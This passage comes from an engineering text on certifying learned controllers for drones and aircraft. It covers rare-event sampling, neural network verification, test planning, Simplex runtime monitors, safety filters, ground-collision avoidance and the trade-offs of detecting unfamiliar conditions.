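If the tests include a severe gust half the time and a weak motor half the time, a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure carries a weight of four in a million. The expected estimate is then one in a million, the correct value, and 1,000 runs give it a standard error of about 5%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 300 million runs for the same precision.

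The gain depends on $p$, which is often the least certain number in the calculation. Cold weather, for example, might bring both strong gusts and weak batteries. If motors are weak in 5% of flights with severe gusts instead of 0.1%, the true failure probability is 50 times the estimate. The altered sampling must also cover every type of failure. Tests that concentrate on gusts and motors may include hardly any flights with a blinded camera, in which case the estimate looks precise but omits that hazard.

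When nobody knows which conditions matter, engineers can search for failures in stages. They take the tenth of runs that came closest to an obstacle, generate variations of those, keep the closest tenth again, and repeat. Six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million, and each stage may need only about 1,000 runs. This works if near misses lead towards collisions, so it does not help with a software fault that has no near misses.

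A learned opponent, like the one that knocked over the ANYmal robot, finds failures faster still, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. One failure inside the declared set is enough to reject a robustness claim. If the opponent finds no failures, the controller may be robust or the opponent may be weak. A tester can tell these apart to some extent by running the same search on a controller with a known defect.

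### Proof for every input

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues for formal verification from EASA's own objectives, on the grounds that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large space of inputs. It describes Reluplex as the first solver of its kind built for deep neural networks. Reluplex's developers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

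Many networks consist of neurons that output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Once the solver has fixed which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear formula, and the solver can check a property such as "never turn towards the intruder" by solving a set of linear inequalities. A policy with 192 such neurons, the size of the racing networks, has up to $2^{192}$, or about $6\times10^{57}$, combinations of zero and non-zero neurons. Solvers rule out most of these by showing that the inputs in question can't produce them, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

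A method that takes less computation passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and computes a region that must contain every output. The region is usually too large. For example, if two neurons both compute $\max(0, x)$ and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But for $x$ between −1 and 1, a program that tracks only each neuron's range gives the result a range of −1 to 1, so it can't prove that the result is always zero.

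Training can make this easier. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues also push sets through the policy during training, and penalise it when the set of possible commands is large. Adversarial training uses individual bad inputs and may protect only against similar attacks. With set-based training, verification tools could certify policies for input perturbations up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning, and the certified worst-case performance also improved. Whether that is enough depends on how much error the standard policy tolerated. If it tolerated a tilt error of 0.1 degrees, nine times that would still fall short of the 3-degree errors that the ANYmal robot's estimator sometimes makes.

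A proof about the network does not by itself establish how the drone will behave. The engineer must also propagate the sets through a model of the drone's dynamics, allowing for the model's errors, and the sets tend to grow at every step. EASA calls formal methods promising but says they are currently limited to local evaluations around particular inputs.

| Method | What it gives | What it assumes |
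|---|---|---|
| Random tests of a finished controller | A bound on the failure probability | Independent draws from the conditions of service; no tuning on the tests |
| Scenario approach | A design and a bound from the same draws | The same kind of draws; a convex problem with few adjustable numbers |
| PAC-Bayes bound | A bound on the average cost in new environments | The same distribution of environments; bounded costs; a prior fixed in advance |
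| Importance sampling | An estimate for rare failures | Correct probabilities; a simulator that is accurate at the extremes; tests that reach every way of failing |
| Formal verification | Proof for every input in a set | A set that contains the real inputs; a plant model that covers the real plant; the same network in the proof and in the product |

### A test plan

The engineers freeze the controller and write down the requirements and the number of runs before testing begins. The plan below separates four groups of conditions because success in one group is weak evidence of success in the next. It assumes that the training ranges match the declared set for the imaginary drone.

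| Conditions | Examples | Tests | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | 1 kg, wind of 6 m/s | 4,603 random simulated flights and 59 real ones | Failure rate with its interval; time lost against the specialist |
| At its edge | 2 kg, 10 m/s, weakest motors and longest delay, singly and together | 100 runs at each of the 16 corners, then a search by a learned opponent | The worst result and where it occurred |
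| Outside it | 2.5 kg; 13 m/s; sites in the two new towns | Steps of 10% beyond each limit until the drone fails; one landing at each of 299 sites | The first failure beyond each limit; the success rate at new sites |
| Of a new kind | A swinging parcel, ice on a propeller, the downwash of another drone | A few runs of each, first in a safe area | What happened and how bad it was, with no percentage |

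If none of the 59 real flights fails, they show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. They also check the simulator. If the real drone strays further from its path than almost any simulated drone did under the same load and wind, the 4,603 simulated successes are weak evidence until the engineers find the reason.

The corners, where every quantity is at one end of its range, are worth testing because random draws rarely come near them. Four quantities have 16 corners, but 30 have more than a billion, so a search must replace testing every one.

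The tests at 2.5 kg show how the drone fails. It does not have to succeed at that weight, which is beyond its declared limit. A controller that drifts slowly off its path at 2.3 kg is safer than one that flies perfectly up to 2.1 kg and then tumbles, since operators will sometimes misjudge a parcel's weight.

Conditions of a new kind have no distribution to sample from, so a pass rate would apply only to the conditions the tester listed. The best people to write that list are probably those who did not build the simulator, such as pilots, maintenance staff and investigators of earlier accidents. Once the designers have used a listed condition to improve the controller, it is no longer new, and the next test needs a different one.

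### Common errors

The most common error is to test on new samples from the training distribution and call the result generalisation. This use of the word fits EASA's definition, which makes the error harder to notice. But the test provides no evidence about how the controller will perform in new towns or with heavier parcels, and readers of a safety report will usually assume that it does. The report should state which conditions the designers held out, and from which stage of the work.

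Reusing a test set is nearly as common. If engineers try 20 versions of a controller, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and give each its own series of 459 runs, there is about an 18% chance that at least one version passes. If they select that version and quote 99% confidence, that figure is wrong. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, and that the applicant may need a new one. A new test set is expensive for a physical drone, so it is better to use the cheaper simulated tests first and keep the new towns until the end.

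Teams make some errors in choosing which runs to count. They often leave out crashes they blame on hardware, but if the product has the same hardware, its customers will have the same crashes. Some teams add simulated and real flights into one total, although even 10,000 simulated flights cannot reveal an effect that the simulator doesn't model.

A manufacturer can avoid admitting that a requirement has failed by claiming, after each crash, that the conditions were outside the operating domain. Sometimes this is true, and the declared limits show it. Suppose a drone's declared domain mentions only load, wind and temperature. If wet snow on the propellers brings the drone down while all three are within their limits, the requirement has failed. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the declared domain only because its description lacks a parameter. The manufacturer should add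 snow to the description, decide whether the drone may fly in it, and repeat the tests that this decision affects.

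## Monitoring and fallback in operation

Any list of test conditions will omit something, such as wet snow. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider such "unknown unknowns" unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world. Some risk also remains within the declared limits after testing, since the imaginary delivery drone could stray too far from its path in 0.05% of flights and still meet its requirement. Engineers can limit the harm with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the controller during operation and can switch control to a fallback.

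### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

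A controller's commands are harder to check, because nobody can say at each moment what the right command is. But engineers can check whether a simple controller could still rescue the plant afterwards. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Design a simple fallback controller and verify it.
2. Work out its recoverable region, which is the set of states from which it can bring the plant back without breaking a safety limit.
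3. Let the more capable controller run, and use a model to predict the state that each of its commands would produce.
4. If that state is inside the recoverable region, send the command to the plant. If it is outside, or if no command arrives in time, send the fallback's command.
5. Return control to the capable controller only when the plant is well inside the region, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

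*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule in one line. With $u_{\text{des}}$ for the capable controller's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ for the fallback's, $\hat x$ for the predicted state and $\mathcal{R}$ for the recoverable region, it is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \hat x(u_{\text{des}}) \in \mathcal{R} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

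The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states that look acceptable at the moment, as the car braking on ice showed.

An unstable plant leaves the monitor little time. Take the earlier plant $\dot x = px + u$ with $|u| \le U$, which nothing can recover once $|x|$ exceeds $U/p$. Suppose that the monitor checks only the present state, every $T$ seconds, and that a faulty controller might push at full strength in the wrong direction until the next check. The monitor then has to switch as soon as

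$$|x| > \frac{U}{p}\left(2e^{-pT} - 1\right).$$

With the X-29's unstable pole of 6 rad/s, a monitor that checks every 20 milliseconds must switch at 77% of the true limit, and one that checks every 100 milliseconds must switch at 10%. A deviation doubles in 0.116 seconds, and if the checks are further apart than that, no state is safe. Predicting the effect of each command, as in step 3, avoids most of this loss if the model is accurate.

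Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller is active. Engineers also have to verify that faults in the normal controller's software cannot corrupt or delay the secondary controller.

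### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor either passes a command or replaces it completely. A safety filter changes the command by as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \text{ keeping the plant in the safe set.}$$

The constraint is often a control barrier condition like the one in the braking example. Suppose a drone must not cross a line at distance $d$, and the filter limits its speed towards the line to $\alpha d$, with $\alpha = 1$ per second. If the policy commands 2 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the drone is 2 m away, then reduces the speed to 1 m/s at 1 m and 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m. If the drone can brake at 4 m/s², a Simplex monitor could leave it at 2 m/s until it was 0.5 m away, then brake fully. The filter gives smoother motion than the monitor but intervenes earlier.

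### A pendulum and a rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the arrangement on two real machines at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa. On each machine, a supervising program called a hypervisor split a single computer board into two isolated parts. A neural network ran on ordinary Linux in the part the team treated as untrustworthy. The other part held the fallback and the monitor, and only that part could send commands to the motors.

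The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The network learned to keep the pole balanced upright in simulation, with random pushes, and the fallback was a standard linear controller. The monitor computed an index $x^\top P x$ every 2 milliseconds, where the state $x$ consists of the two angles and their rates of change. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor switched to the fallback at 1 and back to the network below 0.1, which is about a third of the way from balance to the edge.

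The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove a 20-metre course of corridors using laser distance measurements. As the rover neared an obstacle, its fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally brought it to a full stop that a person had to clear.

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| A strong push on the pendulum | The network drove the pole towards falling; the fallback caught it, and the network later resumed |
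| The rover commanded towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s | The limits slowed it and it stopped before the wall |
| A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | It triggered a stop within one laser scan, 100 milliseconds |
| A simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | The rover weaved and the limits slowed it, but it finished the course without an emergency stop |

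These are demonstrations, with no count of how often each rescue succeeded. They do show how tight the timing can be, since a round trip to the pendulum's network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The team also lacked the computing time for the prediction in step 3, so they relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable region instead. In simulations that varied the pendulum's parameters by 5%, they had found no state in the estimated region from which the fallback failed.

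The team had kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's maximum speed of 1 m/s. The attack showed that this assumption was weak by removing the limit. The rover still avoided the walls at 2 m/s, but the original reasoning did not apply at that speed.

### Automatic recovery from a dive

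*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and the backup was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

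*Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article by Shapiro, describes a ground-collision avoidance system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. The system warns the pilot first. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then hands back control. The designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

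The FAA VAIL Project, a research effort on a version for light aircraft, explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) had already found that pilots tuned out ground-collision warnings, or switched them off, because so many were false.

In flight tests, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This record is much stronger evidence than the pendulum or the rover provides, because it includes real emergencies.

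A version for light aircraft has performed less well. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested NASA's software on a simulated Cessna 172. The software took over in 49,804 of 64,493 simulated flights and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those. In the other 771, the aircraft hit the ground despite the recovery manoeuvre. Many of these crashes happened in steep mountains and near the aircraft's stall speed, where it has little ability to climb.

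Recordings of 3,377 hours of real Cessna flights were replayed through the software to measure how often it would interfere. It would have taken control 6,757 times, about twice an hour, and at least once in 34% of flights. A few activations were justified, as when a pilot practised emergency landings, and errors in the recorded altitude caused some others. Most happened near runways, although the software already ignored collisions predicted inside a rectangle around each known runway. Larger rectangles would reduce false alarms but also remove protection in places where aircraft fly low.

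### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Designers of a ground-collision monitor can describe the hazard exactly. A monitor for conditions that nobody has described must instead look for signs that the plant or its surroundings no longer match the design.

One sign is motion that the model does not predict. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) computes the difference between the measured motion and the motion predicted from the commands, then smooths it to reduce noise. If the smoothed difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor switches to the fallback, even if the plant is still inside its recoverable region.

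Smoothing prevents some false alarms but delays true ones. Suppose ice on a drone's propellers causes a sudden, lasting shortfall of 1.5 m/s² in upward acceleration, and the alarm threshold is 1 m/s². With a filter time constant of 0.5 seconds, the ice triggers the alarm after 0.55 seconds, and a gust that causes the same shortfall for only 0.2 seconds doesn't trigger it. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the ice triggers the alarm after 0.11 seconds, but the gust triggers it too.

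Other monitors examine the policy's input. They may measure how far the current camera image is from the training images, or run several separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. These methods can miss mistakes the policy makes in familiar-looking scenes. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, for example, every shape on the screen had appeared in training, and several agents trained on the same levels would probably all have run past the coin. Troubitsyna and colleagues suggest plausibility checks, which use a model of how objects move and compare successive measurements. A pedestrian who appears in only one frame would fail such a check.

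### False alarms and missed departures

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if true departures from the tested conditions are rare. Let $p$ be the share of flights with a departure, $s$ the share of departures that the monitor detects, and $f$ the share of ordinary flights in which it raises a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose one flight in 1,000 leaves the tested conditions. The table compares two thresholds for the same monitor over 100,000 flights, 100 of which leave those conditions.

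| Setting | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: $s=99\%$, $f=2\%$ | 99 | 1 | 1,998 | 95% |
| Less sensitive: $s=90\%$, $f=0.2\%$ | 90 | 10 | 200 | 69% |

The sensitive setting catches nine more departures but raises about 1,800 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed departure does at least 200 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a minute for a warehouse rover, but it could endanger a light aircraft about to land by making it climb unnecessarily. Many cautious stops can also do a lot of harm together, as Waymo's stalled cars showed.

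Engineers also need to distinguish the false-alarm rate per check from the rate per flight. A monitor that runs 50 times a second makes 30,000 checks in a ten-minute flight. If each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 3% of flights will have at least one, a higher rate than that of the sensitive setting in the table.

### When the fallback fails too

A fallback has its own operating domain. The light aircraft's recovery manoeuvre needs enough airspeed to climb. The rover's speed limits suit the one slippery corridor where the team set them by experiment. On a slipperier floor, the rover would need more room to stop.

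The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary Simplex can fail when damage changes the plant, because engineers derived both the fallback and its recoverable region from a model of the undamaged plant. In the unstable plant above, losing 30% of the actuator's force shrinks the recoverable region by 30%. A monitor that still uses the old limit may let the plant go 43% beyond the new limit before switching to the fallback.

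The proposed remedy is a fallback designed to tolerate a stated amount of unexplained motion, such as that caused by friction from a cart's damaged wheels. But the proof assumes that engineers know a bound on the unexplained motion, that failures do not follow each other too quickly, and that no sensor or actuator fails, so the guarantee does not cover the weakened actuator.

Shared sensors create the same problem. According to NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a ground-collision system needs a correct position, a terrain map and a working autopilot. If the position is wrong, the monitor may miss the danger and the fallback may steer towards a hill. Separate backups can also mislead. In an F-16C crash that did not involve Auto GCAS, the main flight instruments failed in dense cloud, and the pilot relied on a standby attitude indicator that contradicted other instruments.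 Torch's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that the investigation found this contributed substantially to the accident.

Some plants have no safe stop. The rover can cut its motors, but the pendulum falls if its controller does nothing, and so does a drone. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, because its fuel keeps producing heat. The fallback for such a plant has to keep controlling it in the conditions that the monitor has just flagged as unfamiliar. It must therefore be designed for a larger uncertainty set than the controller it replaces, which is realistic only if its task is much easier, such as descending slowly instead of completing a delivery.

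A cautious monitor also limits what the learned policy can do. RAPTOR's policy recovered after a blow tilted the drone by more than 90 degrees. If a simple fallback could not recover from that angle, a Simplex monitor would take over from the policy before the drone tilted that far, and the drone might then crash when the policy would have saved it. Troubitsyna and colleagues expect that safeguarding learned components with conventional ones will increase confidence but considerably reduce the benefits of generalisation.

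### What layering saves

Supporters of layered designs reply that the alternative, verifying the learned controller itself, is harder. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than a high-performance controller, because engineers can ignore speed, comfort and every goal other than safety. The verification work doesn't grow as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when that controller changes. This is an advantage for learned policies, which developers may retrain every few weeks.

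The reduction in testing can be large. Suppose the policy flies 2,995 times without needing a rescue, and the fallback succeeds in all 299 rescues in a separate set of tests. Engineers can then conclude, each with 95% confidence, that the policy needs a rescue in fewer than 0.1% of flights and that the fallback fails in fewer than 1% of rescues. Together, these limits imply with at least 90% confidence that fewer than one flight in 100,000 ends in an accident. Showing this directly at the same confidence would take about 230,000 flights without an accident.

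This calculation holds only if the test rescues resemble the ones that the drone will need in service. If snow on the propellers both confuses the policy and weakens the fallback, rescues in clear weather reveal little about how well the fallback will work in snow. Engineers should therefore start test rescues from states that the policy reached in its own failures, with the snow, weak motor or faulty sensor still present. Hobbs and colleagues accept that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a safety mechanism in place.
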